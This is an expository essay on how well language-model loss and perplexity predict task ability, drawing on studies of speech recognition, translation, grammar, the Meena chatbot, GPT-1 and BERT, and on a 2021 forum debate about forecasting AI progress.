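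However, a late start alone is enough to prevent extrapolation, because MMLU scores that stay at 25 percent can't be used to predict when they will begin to rise. Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if it is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. Under this definition, an ability can appear at a particular model size even if loss follows a smooth scaling law, because the law determines which size first reaches the loss threshold. A developer who knew the threshold could work out how much compute the ability would require. But Du and colleagues found theirs by training models that crossed it, and they warn that there may be no further thresholds for larger models to cross.

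### Equal loss and unequal ability

Loss is an average, so a model's weakness on one kind of text can cancel its strength on another. The hypothetical models below have the same loss on a collection of text in which 1 percent of the tokens are digits in the answers to sums.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on prose, 99 percent of tokens | 2.500 | 2.478 |
| Loss on answers to sums, 1 percent of tokens | 0.100 | 2.300 |
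| Average loss | 2.476 | 2.476 |
| Chance of getting a three-digit answer right | 74% | 0.1% |

Model B predicts prose less than 1 percent better than Model A, and this is enough to hide the fact that it can't add.

Real networks can also differ in which tokens they predict well. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, with LSTMs, an older type that processes text one token at a time. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of parameters did, but they were worse at predicting later ones. A larger LSTM might match a transformer's average loss, but it would probably be better at early tokens and worse at late ones. That would matter for few-shot testing, in which a model has to use examples from much earlier in its input.

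How often this happens depends on how similar the models are. Du and colleagues used the same training text, tokenizer and architecture for every model, and models with the same loss had nearly the same scores on all 12 tasks, whether a small model had reached that loss after long training or a large one after short training. They got the same result from 28 smaller models, each trained separately on 33 to 500 billion tokens. When they plotted the scores against compute instead, for most tasks the models no longer fell on one curve. Within a family of similar models, loss can be a better guide to ability than size or compute.

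The published results for Meta's LLaMA models follow the same pattern, except that the largest model, early in its training, did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that this comes from the way Meta smoothed its curves.

The pattern is less reliable when developers change the training text. Shin and colleagues (2022) found that when models are trained on text from different sources, the one with lower perplexity doesn't always do better on few-shot tests. LLaMA-13B scored higher on MMLU than GPT-3, which had 13 times as many parameters and used more compute. Du and colleagues attribute this to LLaMA's larger and better-filtered training set. They add that the losses of models trained on different text can't be compared directly, so "equal loss" has a clear meaning only if both models are tested on the same text, with an adjustment for their tokenizers.

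In work that began in 2021, Yi Tay and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining loss could perform differently after fine-tuning. They traced the difference to architecture by comparing standard transformers with Switch Transformers, which send each token through only part of the network. They also studied how a model's shape affects its performance after fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues had found that shape hardly matters for loss, but they didn't fine-tune their models, so their finding can't show that models of different shapes learn a task equally well.

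Hong Liu and colleagues (2022) studied the same question across model sizes and training algorithms. In their theory, models with equal pretraining loss can differ after fine-tuning even when that loss is almost the lowest possible. This is compatible with the GPT-2 paper's argument that a model with the lowest possible loss must also be as good as possible at every task in its text, because loss depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to tokens, while fine-tuning starts from its parameters. Two networks can give every token the same probability but compute those probabilities in different ways. They would respond identically to a prompt, yet one might learn a new task from fewer labelled examples.

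These fine-tuning results are therefore a weaker objection to the reasoning behind GPT-3 than they might seem. Brown and colleagues planned to test their model without fine-tuning, so its predictions were what mattered to them. Du and colleagues make a similar distinction. They also point out that most large language models are far from the lowest loss they could reach, so Liu and colleagues' theory does not apply to them.

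### The 2021 exchange over perplexity trends

In November 2021, commenters on the forum LessWrong argued about how much a perplexity trend can predict. They were responding to a transcript in which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether AI would transform the world suddenly or gradually. Matthew Barnett posted a graph of progress on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models. GPT-3 was somewhat ahead of the trend, but Barnett thought ordinary progress would have reached the same point within a year or two.

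Gwern, the author of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, replied that the graph measured the wrong thing. A loss of 0.80 bits per character had turned out to be useful where 0.90 was largely useless, and no one would have expected this from the numbers alone. Gwern argued that perplexity is informative about ability only at the human level and that "it tells you nothing about intermediate levels", as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Gwern then imagined asking a forecaster who relies on such graphs at what loss a model could break into computers, which ability would come after programming, and how much customers would pay for a further improvement of 0.01 bits. The forecaster could answer only by extending the line. Gwern suspected that the line is smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate S-shaped curves, which is the possibility that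 the rarity calculation leaves open.

Yudkowsky agreed, and compared the gradualist argument to a shell game. He complained that its supporters point to a smooth trend in one quantity and then expect people to believe in smooth progress in another. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict the quantities people care about, such as benchmark scores, the jobs AI does and how much customers pay for it. He doubted that Yudkowsky could predict any of these better.

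Another commenter defended perplexity more directly. They expected few abilities to have a highly nonlinear relationship to it, though they allowed that arithmetic might be an exception. A study of Google's chatbot had found an almost straight-line relationship between perplexity and people's ratings of its conversation. Someone else compared the perplexity trend to the steady fall in transistor prices, which nobody could have used to predict the iPhone but which would have justified expecting computers to change the world.

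Edouard Harris suggested that the two sides might be describing the same facts. An ability may improve along a continuous S-shaped curve, but the improvement can look sudden to anyone who sees only the released models, because developers increase model size in large steps. One step can take a model from the bottom of the curve to halfway up, as Harris thought had happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic.

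The commenters had little data to settle the matter. One of them, RomanS, described early BIG-bench results in which the average score rose slowly as models grew from 10 million to 10 billion parameters, and then much faster. Another commenter pointed out that people may prefer to submit tasks that small models fail and larger models might soon pass. The average would then start to rise faster even if nothing unusual happened at 10 billion parameters. The same caution applies to lists of emergent abilities, because researchers are more likely to notice and report a task with a striking jump.

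Gwern was right that nobody could predict the next ability from the perplexity trend. None of the people who replied could name a 2018 forecast of the scale at which few-shot learning would appear, and Barnett conceded that he knew of none. But Gwern overstated the case by claiming that perplexity is uninformative below the human level. Du and colleagues later found strong correlations between loss and scores on all 12 of their tasks, although the models scored well below humans on most of them. The correlation was weakest on MMLU, one of the tests where scores started improving late, but the rank correlation there was still −0.80, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score.

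Those who defended the trend were right that perplexity and ability are often smoothly related, but a smooth relationship is useful for forecasting only after someone has measured it. Vaniver, another commenter, illustrated this with the board game Go. Programs and human professionals both have ratings, so a forecaster can extend the trend in the programs' ratings to estimate when they will reach the professionals' level and start to beat them, even though the number of victories will jump from almost none to many. The forecast works because the professionals' rating is known in advance. The Penn Treebank graph did not show the perplexity at which any particular ability would appear.

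## Lower perplexity and better language: speech, translation, grammar and conversation

Researchers compared perplexity with other measures of success long before GPT-3. In the 1990s, language models were mainly components of larger systems such as speech recognisers, and the people who built those systems wanted to know whether better text prediction would make the whole system more accurate.

### Speech recognition

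A traditional speech recogniser combines two models. The acoustic model scores how well each candidate sentence fits the recorded sound, and the language model scores how probable the sentence is. "Their house" and "there house" sound the same, so only the language model can separate them. Frederick Jelinek and colleagues introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure how difficult a speech recognition task was. Recognisers are usually judged by their word error rate, which is the number of words they get wrong, omit or insert, divided by the number of words spoken.

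Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes an experiment in which Lee and Chen changed only the language model in a speech recogniser. Switching from a model that predicted each word from the previous word to one that used the previous two lowered perplexity by 47 percent, from 110 to 58, and the word error rate by 31 percent, from 7.4 percent to 5.1 percent.

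Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998) were among those who found such a correlation, and Klakow and Peters (2002) studied its shape, as Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, recount. Klakow and Peters found that the relationship was roughly a straight line when both quantities were on logarithmic scales:

log(WER) = α · log(PPL) + β,

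where WER is the word error rate and PPL is the perplexity. The slope α shows how strongly errors respond to perplexity, and β depends on the rest of the recogniser. Lee and Chen's two results imply a slope of about 0.58, so halving the perplexity would remove about a third of the errors. Because perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, the formula also means that each reduction in loss by a fixed amount removes a fixed percentage of errors. Speech researchers therefore had a formula leading from loss to performance on a useful task, which the developers of GPT-3 lacked for theirs.

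The formula worked best when the language models were similar. *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation* (Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf, 1999) noted that perplexity correlated well with errors for simple n-gram models, which predict words from counts of short word sequences, but that others had reported poor correlation for more complicated models. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006) calls the poor correlation well known and suggests that it arises because perplexity measures how well a model predicts correct text, while a recogniser uses the language model to choose between alternatives from the acoustic model. If a model gets better at predicting "elephant", its perplexity falls, but the recogniser makes no fewer errors if it never confused "elephant" with another word.

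Another possibility, proposed in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001), was that errors follow loss more closely than they follow perplexity, though the paper noted that there was little evidence for this. The difference matters because a large percentage fall in perplexity is a small percentage fall in loss. Cutting perplexity from 100 to 80 lowers it by 20 percent, but loss falls only from 4.61 to 4.38 nats, or 5 percent. Under the Kaplan law, ten times the compute lowers loss by 11 percent, so it would remove only about 11 percent of errors if errors fell in proportion to loss. Lee and Chen found a larger improvement, with errors falling by 31 percent when loss fell by 13 percent.

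Zeineldeen and colleagues tested the relationship again with modern recognisers. They found that a single straight line no longer fits, so they fitted one slope for low perplexities and another for high ones. The last column below is calculated from these slopes.

| Speech and range of perplexity | Fitted slope | Errors removed by halving perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks, below 50 | 0.267 | 17% |
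| English audiobooks, above 50 | 0.092 | 6% |
| Spanish conversation and calls, below 450 | 0.046 | 3% |
| Spanish conversation and calls, above 450 | 0.014 | 1% |

In both languages, lowering perplexity reduced errors more when perplexity was already low. The effect was weak in Spanish, probably because modern recognisers learn some language modelling from the transcripts they train on. The Spanish language models trained on only about six times as much text as those transcripts contained, compared with about 80 times for English, so the English models had more to add.

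A second type of English recogniser showed this more clearly. The slope was almost zero (0.011) when the added outside language model had a perplexity above 100, but 0.200 when it was below 100. The recogniser's own internal language model had a perplexity of 110. Apparently, an outside model had to predict better than the internal one before further improvements to it made much difference.

Some changes in perplexity had little or no effect on speech recognition errors, because a lower perplexity helps a recogniser only if the language model also gets better at choosing between sentences. Zeineldeen and colleagues made one language model's probabilities more or less extreme, which varied its perplexity from 34 to 135. After they retuned the recogniser, the error rate stayed between 3.71 and 3.87 percent, because the adjustment had changed how confident the model was but hardly changed which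 sentences it ranked higher. They also tested Qwen2, a family of general-purpose language models. Using a line break to mark the end of a sentence cut one Qwen2 model's perplexity from 356 to 167, but the error rate remained 4.42 percent.

### Translation

Statistical translation systems, the dominant kind in the 2000s, used language models in much the same way. When a system translated Arabic into English, a translation model scored how well each candidate translation matched the Arabic, and a language model scored how probable the candidate was as English. The translation model had to learn from texts that existed in both languages, which were scarce, but the language model could learn from any English text.

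In 2005 Franz Och, a researcher at Google, gave a talk showing that translations improved each time this second model was trained on more text. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes the talk from the memory of a co-author who was there. The largest system was trained on well over a trillion words and beat the previous best by a margin that the audience had thought impossible.

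Google published the method two years later in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007). The paper's n-gram models were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens and contained up to 300 billion distinct word sequences. Translation quality was measured with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. According to *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models* (Monz, 2011), each doubling of news text added about 0.5 BLEU points, and each doubling of general web text added about 0.15. At those rates, ten times as much text would add about 1.7 points for news and 0.5 for general web text.

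This was a scaling law for a useful task, 13 years before the Kaplan laws, and Saphra and colleagues note how similar the two look. But it relates translation quality directly to the amount of text, rather than to perplexity. The gain also varied threefold depending on the source of the text.

Other results connect quality more directly to the language model's probabilities. Schwenk and Koehn (2008), in *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, gained over 2 BLEU points by choosing between candidate translations with a different kind of language model, which represents words as points in a continuous space. Monz tested the connection without a translation system. He cut correct English sentences into chunks of about three words and shuffled the chunks 500 times for each sentence. The probability that an n-gram model gave each shuffled version had a correlation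 of 0.71 with its BLEU score, so the model's probabilities accounted for about half of the variation in BLEU. For a model that used only parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the correlation was 0.01.

The steady gains from larger n-gram models didn't last. Saphra and colleagues recount that neural translation abruptly displaced statistical systems after about a decade of growth. A forecaster in 2007 could have extrapolated the trend for n-gram models, but couldn't have used it to predict what method would replace them.

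In speech recognition and translation, the language model chose between candidates that another part of the system had helped to produce. Better choices made the system more accurate, but that improvement did not show that a language model could translate by itself, as GPT-3 would have to.

### Topic models

A 2009 study of topic models gave a reason to doubt that better prediction always brings other benefits. A topic model sorts documents into themes, or topics, based on which words occur together. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and the most probable words in one might be "film", "theater" and "director". Researchers often judged these models by how well they predicted the words in unseen documents, and assumed that the topics would make sense to people.

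*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested that assumption. The researchers trained three kinds of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 or 150 topics. They then took the five most probable words from a topic, added a word that didn't belong, and paid people online to find it. Most people can pick out "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess if a topic's words have nothing in common.

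The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to appear together, usually predicted unseen documents best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, its loss was 7.39 per word, against 7.43 and 7.44 for the other two models. But people were least likely to spot the added word in its topics. Chang and colleagues suggest that the added word may sometimes have come from a closely related topic, which would make it harder to spot.

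The differences in loss in that comparison are small, and the correlated model didn't do best on every collection. A second result involves only one kind of model. As pLSI, the oldest of the three, was given more topics, its loss on Wikipedia fell from 7.54 to 7.44, but people became worse at finding the added word.

The study's warning applies less strongly to GPT-3 than to topic models. The volunteers judged the model's internal parts, the lists of words it used to make predictions. Someone who asks a language model to translate a sentence sees only the output and doesn't need to understand how the network represents words. Topic models also ignore word order, so they could not generate sentences.

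### Grammar

Grammar is a better test of the argument that predicting text requires understanding it, because grammar clearly affects which word comes next. Researchers can test a model without further training by comparing the probabilities it gives to two nearly identical sentences. A model that has learned subject-verb agreement should give "the author laughs" a higher probability than "the author laugh".

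van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, used such pairs to test whether larger models with more data know more grammar. They trained 125 LSTMs, the older alternative to transformers. The networks had between 100 and 1,600 units in each of two layers, and they trained on between 2 million and 80 million words of Wikipedia.

Larger networks did better up to 400 units per layer, but did not improve further at 800 or 1,600. Accuracy rose when the training set grew from 2 million to 10 million words and from 20 million to 40 million, but not from 10 million to 20 million or from 40 million to 80 million.

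Averages hid large differences between constructions. When the verb came right after its subject, models trained on at least 10 million words were over 99 percent accurate. When they had to choose between "has" and "have" in sentences like "the movies the security guard has are good", accuracy levelled off at around 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy in choosing between "himself" and "themselves" after a relative clause stayed between 61 and 76 percent, whatever the size of the model or training set.

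van Schijndel and colleagues then estimated how much text an LSTM would need to match people. They assumed that every further doubling would remove the same percentage of errors as the step from 20 million to 40 million words, which was the largest improvement after the first step. Even so, every construction on which the models still fell short would need more than 10 billion tokens, and most would need trillions to reach 99.99 percent accuracy. They called this impractically large. Five years later, Du and colleagues trained each of the models in their study of loss thresholds on at least 2.5 trillion tokens. The estimate may have been reasonable for LSTMs, but the conclusion that no one could supply the data was wrong.

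van Schijndel and colleagues also compared their LSTMs with GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, and BERT, a network from Google that learns to fill in missing words. Both are transformers, and they had trained on 1 billion and 3.3 billion words. They did no better than the LSTMs in seven of ten tests of agreement between subjects and verbs. The comparison was rough, because the scoring differed and the researcher who tested the transformers had used less common verbs. BERT was also at a disadvantage, since it normally sees the words on both sides of a gap and here saw only those before it.

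None of this measured perplexity directly. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) compared models' perplexity with their scores on 34 sets of grammar tests. It appeared in May 2020, the month OpenAI described GPT-3. One of the more demanding tests used sentences like "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers first take "kicked" as the main verb and are surprised by "found". They are less surprised if the sentence begins "The child who was kicked" or "The child forgotten". To pass, a model had to give "found" a higher probability in these clearer versions. Adding "who was" also had to help less with "forgotten", which was already clear, than with "kicked". Guessing would pass about a quarter of the tests.

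Hu and colleagues trained four kinds of neural network on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of newspaper text. On 42 million tokens, an ordinary LSTM had a perplexity of 57, while a network that also learned from diagrams of each sentence's grammatical structure had a worse perplexity of 70. But networks of the second kind scored higher than LSTMs on grammar overall. Leaving out GPT-2, they found no simple relationship between perplexity and grammar scores, especially among networks trained on the same amount of text.

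Grammar scores followed perplexity more closely for the GPT-2 networks, which Hu and colleagues trained from scratch. When trained on 1 million tokens, GPT-2 had by far the worst perplexity of the neural models, 530, and did badly on grammar. When trained on 42 million, it had the best perplexity, 32, and was among the best on grammar. But part of that success seems to have come from its vocabulary of word fragments, which OpenAI had built from much more text. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on whole words instead, its perplexity was still good but its grammar score fell sharply.

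More text brought little benefit past a certain point. A GPT-2 model trained on 14 million tokens scored about as well as OpenAI's released version, which had trained on more than a hundred times as much text. But the largest GPT-2 scored higher than any other model in the study.

These results fit the later finding by Du and colleagues that loss is a good guide to ability among similar models trained on the same text. They are evidence against using perplexity to compare models with different architectures or vocabularies, but the developers of GPT-3 were enlarging one architecture and keeping its vocabulary. The grammar studies were still discouraging for them, because the results suggested that ordinary networks learned some rules slowly and that changing the design could help more than adding a lot of text.

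### The most likely text

A model with a low loss can still write badly. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) showed that when a program searches for the continuation to which a language model assigns the highest probability, the resulting text tends to be dull and repetitive.

Even a perfect predictor would have this problem, so it is compatible with lower loss meaning better language. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although anyone who saw it would suspect a trick. A typical sequence has about 40 tails, even though each such sequence is individually less likely. Written language similarly contains many words that are not the most probable choice, and text without any of them doesn't look like a person wrote it.

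To turn a language model's probabilities into text, a program either searches for the most probable sequence of words or draws each word at random according to its probability. This step is called decoding, and changing the method can produce very different text from the same model without changing its loss. Comparing loss with writing quality therefore requires keeping the decoding method fixed, as a group at Google did a few months later.

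### Meena

In January 2020, the month Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described Google's chatbot Meena. It had 2.6 billion parameters, more than GPT-2. Google trained it only to predict the next token of a reply, using 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Training took 30 days on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores.

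They also trained versions with different numbers of layers, lengths of training and variants of the transformer. All versions used the same dataset, so their perplexities were comparable. They asked people to judge the replies, which makes this the closest thing before GPT-3 to a direct test of whether lower perplexity brings better language.

The judges decided whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question was necessary because a chatbot can make sense by saying almost nothing. To show this, Adiwardana and colleagues wrote a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges said that 70 percent of its replies made sense and none were specific. For DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft, they said that only 62 percent made sense. The final score is the average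 of the percentages for sense and specificity, which gave the trivial program 35 percent and DialoGPT 51 percent.

In one form of the test, each version replied to the same 1,477 short conversations, and five people judged each reply. In the other, people chatted with each version about anything they liked, in 100 conversations of 14 to 28 turns.

Versions with lower perplexity scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear. Perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variation in scores between versions in the free conversations (R² = 0.93) and 94 percent in the fixed ones. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and scored 72 percent. People talking to each other scored 86 percent, because they nearly always made sense but were specific only three quarters of the time. Mitsuku and Cleverbot, two well-known chatbots that relied on handwritten rules or stored replies, each scored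 56 percent.

Adiwardana and colleagues wrote that the correlation between perplexity and people's judgements of conversation surprised them. Earlier studies had found that automatic measures, including BLEU, agreed poorly with such judgements. Perplexity is a particularly convenient measure because training already reduces it.

They suggested that lowering perplexity further might bring the human score of 86 percent within reach, but wrote that it was "unclear whether the trend will continue" at lower perplexities. The trend can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100 percent and perplexity has a minimum. Nobody knew whether that minimum was low enough for a score of 86 percent.

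Decoding also greatly affected the score. For the main comparison, every version generated 20 random replies and used the most probable one, which scored about 10 points higher than using a single random reply. Choosing from 400 replies made the chatbot less sensible, which fits the finding that extremely likely text reads badly. When a program searched directly for the most probable answer to "Why do you like the ocean?", the top results were "Why don't you like the ocean?" and "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Random sampling produced less probable but more natural answers, such as "The sea sounds cool and it's really satisfying to swim in."

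Limiting the random choice to the 40 most probable tokens at each step raised the best version's score from 72 to 74 percent. A handwritten rule against repeating earlier replies then raised it to 79 percent, partly because about a third of its conversations had been repetitive towards the end. Together, these changes closed half the gap between Meena's score and people's without lowering the model's perplexity.

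Meena is good evidence that lower perplexity brings better conversation among versions of one chatbot. But the test was favourable, because Meena was both trained and tested on conversation. GPT-3's developers, by contrast, expected a model trained on general text to improve at translation, arithmetic and answering questions, most of which make up a small part of that text.

A reply can also make sense without being true or helpful. In one published example, another speaker says that their favourite island is Fiji, and Meena replies that it has been there once and found it the most beautiful place it had ever been. The judges marked this reply as both sensible and specific, although it is false, because a chatbot can't travel, and tells someone planning a holiday nothing useful.

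The fixed conversations were mostly small talk about hobbies, opinions and feelings. Adiwardana and colleagues pointed out that the conversations included no questions such as how fast a cheetah is or what 1 + 1 is. They said a broader test could measure other skills, including question answering and deep reasoning.

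## Evidence from fine-tuning, 2017 to 2019

The scaling bet's second premise is that lower loss brings better performance on tasks. Besides the Meena study, much of the evidence for this before GPT-3 came from fine-tuning pretrained models on labelled examples.

A network without pretraining starts from random parameters, so it has to learn both English and the task from the labelled examples. If a pretrained network scores higher after training on the same examples, it must have learned something the task requires from predicting text. If pretrained networks with lower loss tend to score higher, that directly supports the second premise.

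### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reported an early result from OpenAI. The researchers trained an LSTM to predict Amazon product reviews one byte (roughly one character) at a time. The 82 million reviews came to 38 billion bytes, and training took about a month on four graphics processors. The network reached a loss of 1.12 bits per byte. Its training used no labels marking reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

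The researchers then ran labelled sentences from film reviews through the network, recorded the values of its 4,096 internal units at the end of each sentence, and trained a simple classifier on those values. This method is closely related to fine-tuning but leaves the network's parameters unchanged. The classifier judged 91.8 percent of the sentences correctly. It needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat the previous best of 90.2 percent, which came from a combination of 30 models.

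A single unit held most of the information about sentiment. On a set of longer film reviews, a classifier that used only whether this unit was above or below a threshold was 92.3 percent accurate, compared with 92.9 percent for one that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the network wrote mostly favourable or unfavourable reviews. The network probably learned to track sentiment because a reviewer's opinion affects many of the words that follow, so tracking it lowers the loss. Radford and colleagues suggested this explanation but called the question open.

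The sentiment neuron is a clear example of an ability that arose from prediction alone. But it was found in one network at one loss, so we can't tell from it how fast abilities improve as loss falls. The researchers also trained the network on product reviews because they wanted to classify reviews. It did poorly at judging how similar in meaning two sentences from image descriptions were. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, 10,000 times as many labelled examples raised its accuracy by only a little over one percentage point, to 95.2 percent, slightly below that of a simple classifier based on short word sequences.

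### GPT-1

OpenAI next trained on more varied text and adapted the whole network to each task. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) describes the model now called GPT-1, a 12-layer transformer. It learned to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books and reached a perplexity of 18.4.

To fine-tune it, the researchers wrote each labelled example as one sequence of tokens. If the task was to compare two sentences, they put a separator between them. The network converts the last token of the sequence into a list of numbers, h, and a new layer with parameters W converts h into a probability for each possible label:

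P(label | text) = softmax(hW),

where softmax turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training raises the probability of the correct label by adjusting both W and the parameters learned in pretraining. Three passes through the labelled examples were usually enough.

GPT-1 beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 datasets. When the researchers trained the same network on the labelled examples without pretraining, its average score over eight tasks was 59.9, compared with 74.7 with pretraining.

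They also tested whether GPT-1 could do tasks before any fine-tuning, and how its performance changed during pretraining. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. For reading comprehension, they chose the answer whose tokens had the highest average log probability given the passage and question. They used similar methods to judge whether sentences were grammatical and to work out what a pronoun referred to. Performance on these tasks rose steadily during pretraining, measured on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the best specialised system.

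This plot bears more directly on the second premise than the fine-tuning scores do, because the network had seen no labelled examples and the only thing that changed was how long it had been trained to predict text. However, the plot shows scores against training steps rather than loss, so it doesn't give the improvement per nat of loss.

### BERT in six sizes

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) reported the numbers that GPT-1's plot lacked. They pretrained networks on books and Wikipedia to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. They trained six sizes with otherwise identical settings, measured each one's perplexity on hidden tokens in unseen text, and then fine-tuned it.

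Their largest task was MNLI, a test of inference. Each question has two sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "I don't care" contradicts "I care". Random guessing would get about a third right.

| Layers in the network | Perplexity | Loss in nats | MNLI accuracy | Accuracy on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.84 | 1.76 | 77.9% | 78.6% |
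| 6, with 3 attention heads | 5.24 | 1.66 | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| 6, with 12 attention heads | 4.68 | 1.54 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| 12 | 3.99 | 1.38 | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| 12, wider | 3.54 | 1.26 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 24, wider | 3.23 | 1.17 | 86.6% | 87.0% |

Every reduction in perplexity came with higher accuracy. Devlin and colleagues did not fit a formula to these results. The last column comes from a least-squares fit calculated here from their published figures:

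accuracy ≈ 103.7 − 14.3 × ln(perplexity).

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so each reduction of 0.1 nats goes with an increase in accuracy of about 1.4 percentage points. The line accounts for 98 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98). The differences in accuracy between models are also too large to be mainly due to chance. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT models of five sizes many times with different random seeds, and found that overall MNLI accuracy typically varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs of the same size.

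The line can't hold at very low perplexities. It reaches 100 percent at a perplexity of 1.3 and would give a perfect predictor, whose perplexity is 1, an impossible 103.7 percent. It probably fails well before that, because it passes 92 percent at a perplexity of 2.3, and people paid to answer MNLI questions agree with the official answers only about 92 percent of the time.

The table already shows some flattening. Accuracy rose by 17 points per nat from the smallest model to the fourth, but by only 10 from the fourth to the largest. A line fitted to the four smallest models would have predicted 88.0 percent for the largest, 1.4 points too high. That is a fairly good forecast, but it covers a fall in loss of only 0.2 nats.

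The line also fails at high perplexities. A network that gave equal probability to all 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 30,000, and the line would give it an accuracy of −43 percent. But GPT-1's network scored 75.7 percent on MNLI without pretraining, because it could learn from the labelled examples. The relationship between perplexity and accuracy must therefore curve at both ends, and the six models cover only a short stretch of it.

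The relationship also depends on the task. The same kind of fit gives about 13 points per nat for recognising paraphrases and 8 for classifying film reviews, so a developer can't infer the improvement on one task from the improvement on another. Devlin and colleagues drew attention to the paraphrase test because it had only 3,600 labelled examples. They believed they were the first to show convincingly that very large models also help on tasks with so few examples.

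The six models differ in size as well as perplexity, so the larger ones might score higher because larger networks learn better from labelled examples. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), a replication at Facebook, provides a partial check. It reports results for three networks of the same size as the 12-layer model in the table's fourth row, trained with different numbers of sequences between parameter updates. Their perplexities were 3.99, 3.77 and 3.68, and their MNLI scores were 84.7, 84.6 and 85.2 percent respectively, all within 0.7 points of the line. The model with the lowest perplexity scored highest, but the model with the highest perplexity scored 0.1 points above the middle one, and the range of perplexities is too narrow to establish a slope.

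Liu and colleagues then trained a network of BERT's largest size on a similar amount of text, but with about three times as much training and several changes to the procedure. It scored 89.0 percent on MNLI, compared with BERT's 86.6. Ten times as much text raised the score to 89.3 percent, and training five times longer on that text raised it to 90.2. These results show that BERT's score was not the limit for a network of its size, but they can't extend the line because Liu and colleagues did not publish perplexities for these versions.

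A model can have higher average accuracy than another and still do worse on some questions. Zhong and colleagues estimated that, on at least 4 percent of MNLI questions, their largest BERT model was less likely than their smallest to answer correctly, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Only some of those questions had wrong or debatable official answers.

### Perplexities from different training objectives

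GPT-1 had a perplexity of 18.4. At that perplexity, the BERT line predicts an MNLI accuracy of 62 percent, but GPT-1 scored about 82 percent. The prediction fails because the two perplexities measure different things. BERT predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides of it, which is easier than predicting the next token from only the words before it, as GPT-1 does. The models also used different vocabularies and different text.

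Devlin and colleagues tested the effect of the training objective more directly. They trained two networks with the same text, architecture and settings. One predicted hidden tokens from the text on both sides, and the other predicted each next token from the text to its left. The left-to-right network did worse on every task they reported. The difference was small on MNLI (82.1 percent against 83.9) but large on identifying paraphrases (77.5 against 86.5) and finding answers in a passage (77.8 against 87.9). Adding a layer that read in both directions raised the left-to-right network's score on finding answers to 84.9.

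BERT's second training objective was to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. Devlin and colleagues found that removing it lowered accuracy on a question-answering test from 88.4 to 84.9 percent. Liu and colleagues found that scores stayed the same or improved slightly without it. They suggested that Devlin and colleagues might have removed the objective but kept an input format designed for it. Task scores can thus depend on details that a comparison of losses would miss.

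GPT-3, like GPT-1 but unlike BERT, predicted text from left to right. The BERT line was therefore evidence that lower loss helps within one family of models, but OpenAI could not use its slope to predict how much GPT-3 would improve.

### Earlier results on size

Earlier studies had found less benefit from larger models. In *context2vec*, Melamud, Goldberger and Dagan (2016) trained an LSTM to represent the context around a missing word. Increasing the representation from 200 to 600 units improved results significantly, but increasing it to 1,000 didn't seem to help further.

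*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared four language models by using each one's internal values as input to separate systems for four tasks. Increasing an LSTM from two layers to four lowered its perplexity from 39.7 to 37.5, and accuracy on MNLI rose from 79.6 to 80.1 percent. The score for identifying who did what to whom in a sentence rose by 0.1 points, the score for analysing grammatical structure stayed the same, and the score for finding names fell by 0.2 points, which is within the variation between runs.

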